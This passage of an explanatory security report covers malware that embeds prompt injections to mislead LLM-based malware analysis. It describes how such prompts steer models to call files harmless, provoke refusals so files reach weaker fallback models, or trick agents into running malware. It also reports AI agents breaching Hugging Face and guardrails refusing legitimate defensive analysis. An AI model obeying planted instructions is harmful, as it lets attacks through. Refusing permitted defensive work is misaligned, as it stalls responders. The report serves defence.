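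The average may also hide large differences between models. *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with LLMs* (2026) tested how well five LLMs detect and explain PowerShell malware, running each experiment three times. Results varied a lot between models but very little between runs. If embedded prompts work similarly, 35% could mean that a prompt nearly always steers one model in three and hardly ever steers the others. An attacker who knew which model a target used would then succeed much more than 35% of the time, and one who guessed wrong would almost always fail.

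Check Point's result is compatible with all of this. It tested one clumsy prompt from 2025 on two models, while Talos's figure is for the best techniques in a collection that runs to July 2026. The companies may also have counted different outcomes as success, since Check Point looked for a model that abandoned its task and gave the reply specified in the prompt. Two tests are also very few. Even if Skynet's prompt had a 35% chance of working each time, it would fail in two independent tests 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65).

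## What it changes for defenders who use AI

AI analysis is usually one step in a longer process. Software extracts text from a suspicious file, an LLM reads it, and a program turns the model's answer into a verdict that determines whether the file is blocked, allowed to run or passed to an analyst. An embedded prompt acts only on the model, but the harm it does depends mostly on how the defender has built the other steps.

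### Following one file through the process

If a company's mail filter sends FRUITSHELL for AI analysis, the extraction software passes on the comment along with the code. The comment's position at the top of the file may matter. According to Schneier on Security, the campaign that put text about weapons at the start of its files apparently targeted tools that feed the beginning of a file to a model. ESET warns that attackers could also structure a file so that a tool cuts it short or reads only part of it. The extraction software should therefore record how much of the file the model received, and nobody should treat a verdict on part of a file as a verdict on the whole.

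The software could also strip the comments from scripts, which would remove FRUITSHELL's text completely. But this would throw away evidence, and it wouldn't help with a compiled program like Skynet. It may be better to have the model read the script several times with its comments and several times without them, and to treat a reliable change in the verdict as a warning sign.

Talos recommends that the model treat text inside a sample "as evidence, never as instruction". FRUITSHELL's comment is then evidence that the script's author expected an AI reader and made a false claim to it. Developers can write this rule into the model's instructions and mark where the file begins and ends. These measures make prompt injection harder but don't rule it out, and Gaslight's author imitated such markers.

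The rule therefore needs support from outside the model. Crawford and McClure note that it is hard for a model to follow instructions and detect unauthorised ones at the same time, so developers often put defences before or after the model. A filter can check the text before the model reads it, or a program can check that the model's answer is the kind expected. The second check would catch a model that has abandoned its task, but not one that wrongly returns "harmless" in the correct format. Filters can also miss attacks. According to *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), one filter found all 20 planted attacks in text extracted from compiled programs but only 15 of 24 planted functions in decompiled code.

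The program that records the verdict needs a third option besides "malicious" and "not malicious", so that a refusal, a timeout or a garbled answer doesn't count as a clean result. ESET recommends further checks when output is missing. Those checks should be automatic where possible, because ESET expects attackers to push files towards human review just to cause delay.

ESET's other main recommendation is that no single LLM should have sole authority to decide that code is safe. If a company uses the model only to raise extra alarms, an embedded prompt that works does little harm, because the company's other defences still operate. But if the model can dismiss alarms from other tools, perhaps because analysts have too many to read, an attacker can use it to suppress those alarms. An attacker who misleads an AI agent that can run commands may even get it to run the malware, as Sandle (2026)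 reports in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*.

### Detectors that don't read the comment

Signatures and behavioural detection, which monitors what a program does, still work on malware with an embedded prompt. FRUITSHELL's comment doesn't change the code that a signature matches or the connection that the script opens.

Unit 42 found that ordinary methods of this kind were enough to detect the AI-related malware that reached its customers. The fake recipe app, for example, had a valid code-signing certificate, so checks on the file alone initially treated it as legitimate. Behavioural analysis then found that the signer was rare in the organisation and that the file's contents looked packed or encrypted, and a sandbox provided the final verdict.

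Unit 42 was assessing its own company's products, and it doesn't mention an embedded prompt in describing any of the 12 samples. But the app shows why a defender would keep several kinds of detector. Its certificate also falsely suggested that it was safe, and only the check that relied on the certificate failed.

### How the text gives the malware away

An embedded prompt can also make malware easier to find, because the text must be in plaintext to influence the model. Fetterman goes further and argues that it must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable, but an author can encrypt it inside the file and have it decrypted later. A filter placed directly before the model receives the same text as the model. It still has to recognise the prompt, which is easy with a note addressed to AI systems and much harder with Gaslight's imitation error messages.

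FRUITSHELL's comment is unusually easy to search for because other people copied it word for word. Searching for it would find copies of the script that a fingerprint search misses, as well as the unrelated scripts that contain the same two lines. It would not find scripts that reword the comment.

Some legitimate files also contain text written for AI systems, such as programmers' instructions for coding assistants and test prompts published by security researchers. Finding such text is therefore a reason to examine a file more closely, but it doesn't prove that the file is malware.

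CAIRN, which Talos released in September 2026, combines evidence from up to 24 filters. These look for text addressed to AI analysis and for other clues, such as the addresses of AI companies' APIs and signs that a program runs a model locally. They also check behaviour recorded in sandboxes and the labels antivirus engines have given a file.

Fetterman describes three tiers of classification. The lowest shows only that a file contains traces of AI, such as an API address. The next covers combinations of traces that suggest how the malware's author uses or targets AI, including evasion of AI analysis. The highest assigns the file to a named malware family based on confirmed characteristics. CAIRN also draws a graph linking files that share features such as a submitter or a web domain, so an analyst can start from one suspicious comment and find related malware that has no such comment.

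Google has published a simpler search for VirusTotal. *Month of Google TI Search* (Rob_P, 2025), a series on Google's security forum, presents it as a way to find files meant to manipulate security LLMs. The search returns files that contain any of five phrases typical of prompt injection and that the AI engine classified as malicious.

The search covers the AI's written analysis, not the file itself, so it finds a file only if the model mentions one of the five phrases. FRUITSHELL's comment contains none of them, so the search would find the script only if the model happened to use one when describing it. The search also requires a malicious verdict, which excludes every file whose embedded prompt worked. Defenders can learn from the results what attackers are trying, but to find prompts that worked, they would have to search the files' own text and look for files that the AI called harmless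 and another detector flagged.

### An illustration with two detectors

The benefit of a second detector is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 malicious files arrive and that an embedded prompt gets 35 of them past the model. (The 35 echoes Talos's result, which counted test runs steered in the attacker's favour and not files missed.) A second, independent detector catches 90% of malicious files, including 90% of those 35. On average, the two together miss:

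100 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 3.5 files

The second detector alone would miss 10 files, so the model is useful even though the prompt often defeats it. This assumes that an alarm from either one is enough to stop a file. If the model's verdict overrode the second detector's, 35 files would get through, and the company would be better off without the model.

Letting either detector stop a file also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless files, again independently, together they will flag 396 of every 10,000 harmless files, compared with 200 for one alone.

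Real detectors are rarely independent. The second detector in the example misses 10 files. If those were all among the 35 that the model missed, all 10 would get through and the model would have added nothing. Some overlap is likely because an attacker who prepares for AI analysis may well have prepared for other tools too, as the group behind GuardBreaker did. A file's size or heavy disguise may also defeat several detectors.

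ESET suggests using more than one model, along with other detection methods and human experts. A model from another company can help, since some models in JFrog's test identified the file that Claude refused to analyse. But the same text can mislead more than one LLM. A behavioural detector doesn't read the text, so it is less likely to make the same mistake.

### Who should set the guardrails

Refusals are also a problem when nobody has planted anything to cause them. David Bianco argued in an August 2026 newsletter from Cisco Talos that defenders normally have an advantage because they need to notice an attacker at only one step of an attack. In Bianco's view, badly designed guardrails are eroding that advantage. A refusal can slow or halt an automated investigation, and waiting for a person to step in gives the attacker time. Bianco wants each security team to set its own limits and be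 able to lift some of them temporarily when authorised.

The main example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events containing real attack commands, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials and the attacker's data in-house.

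The refusals got in the way, but it's not as clear how much they slowed the work. Hugging Face reports that its AI analysis still took hours instead of the usual days. It recommends that defenders have their own capable model ready before an incident, but adds that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face also explains the problem with simply relaxing the guardrails, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". If claiming to investigate an attack were enough to remove them, attackers would do so, just as one group told Gemini it was taking part in a hacking contest.

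In Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty*, Bianco replies that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, so the restrictions mainly slow down defenders. This is a strong point, given how capable open-weight models have become. But state-backed groups were still using Gemini in 2025 despite its refusals, and Google could see what they asked and close their accounts. Google couldn't have seen their requests if the groups had run a model on their own machines.

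The two sides are also partly talking about different requests. Explaining existing malware helps an attacker less than writing a new exploit would, although an attacker could use the explanation to test how well the malware is disguised. A guardrail that distinguished between these requests would address much of Bianco's complaint.

Defenders can work around refusals in the meantime. *The Safety Penalty* recommends measuring how often a model refuses and describes several alternatives. Running a model on one's own hardware gives full control but is expensive and requires specialist staff. Renting capacity to run a chosen model avoids the need for hardware, but capacity without the provider's filters is often scarce. Organisations in the same industry could share a model if they agreed on the rules. The cheapest option to set up is a gateway that sends refused requests to a smaller, less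 restricted model.

The gateway handles accidental refusals better than those an attacker provokes. An attacker could trigger a refusal to get the file sent to the smaller fallback model, which may be easier to fool. The attackers behind the malicious packages had already combined text meant to trigger refusals with a prompt to call the package clean. The fallback model's verdict should therefore not be enough to clear a file either.

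### Wider access for verified defenders

AI developers have tried checking who is asking when deciding which security requests to refuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which approved defenders get fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis, while filters still block requests to steal credentials or deploy malware.

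In August 2026 the company reorganised this access into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the separate cybersecurity filters around its general models and is meant for most defenders, including those who analyse malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained for tasks such as developing exploits. In a test of advanced requests of that kind, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The general model completed 2% under Daybreak Blue and 1.5% with its usual filters. The test did not measure how often either tier refuses to read malware. OpenAI added a newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November.

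Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers and puts malware analysis in the lowest, Defense Access. Individual researchers can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The two higher tiers cover offensive testing and are open only to organisations. A company that wants to build Anthropic's model into a security product for its customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

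Identity checks make it harder for anyone to pose as a defender, but a criminal could still steal an approved account, so both companies require stronger login security and monitor for misuse. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. Its programme loosens the safeguards on cybersecurity, but the text GuardBreaker's author planted is about nuclear weapons. The model could therefore refuse to analyse a file like that even for a verified analyst, and the software around the model would still have to handle the refusal.
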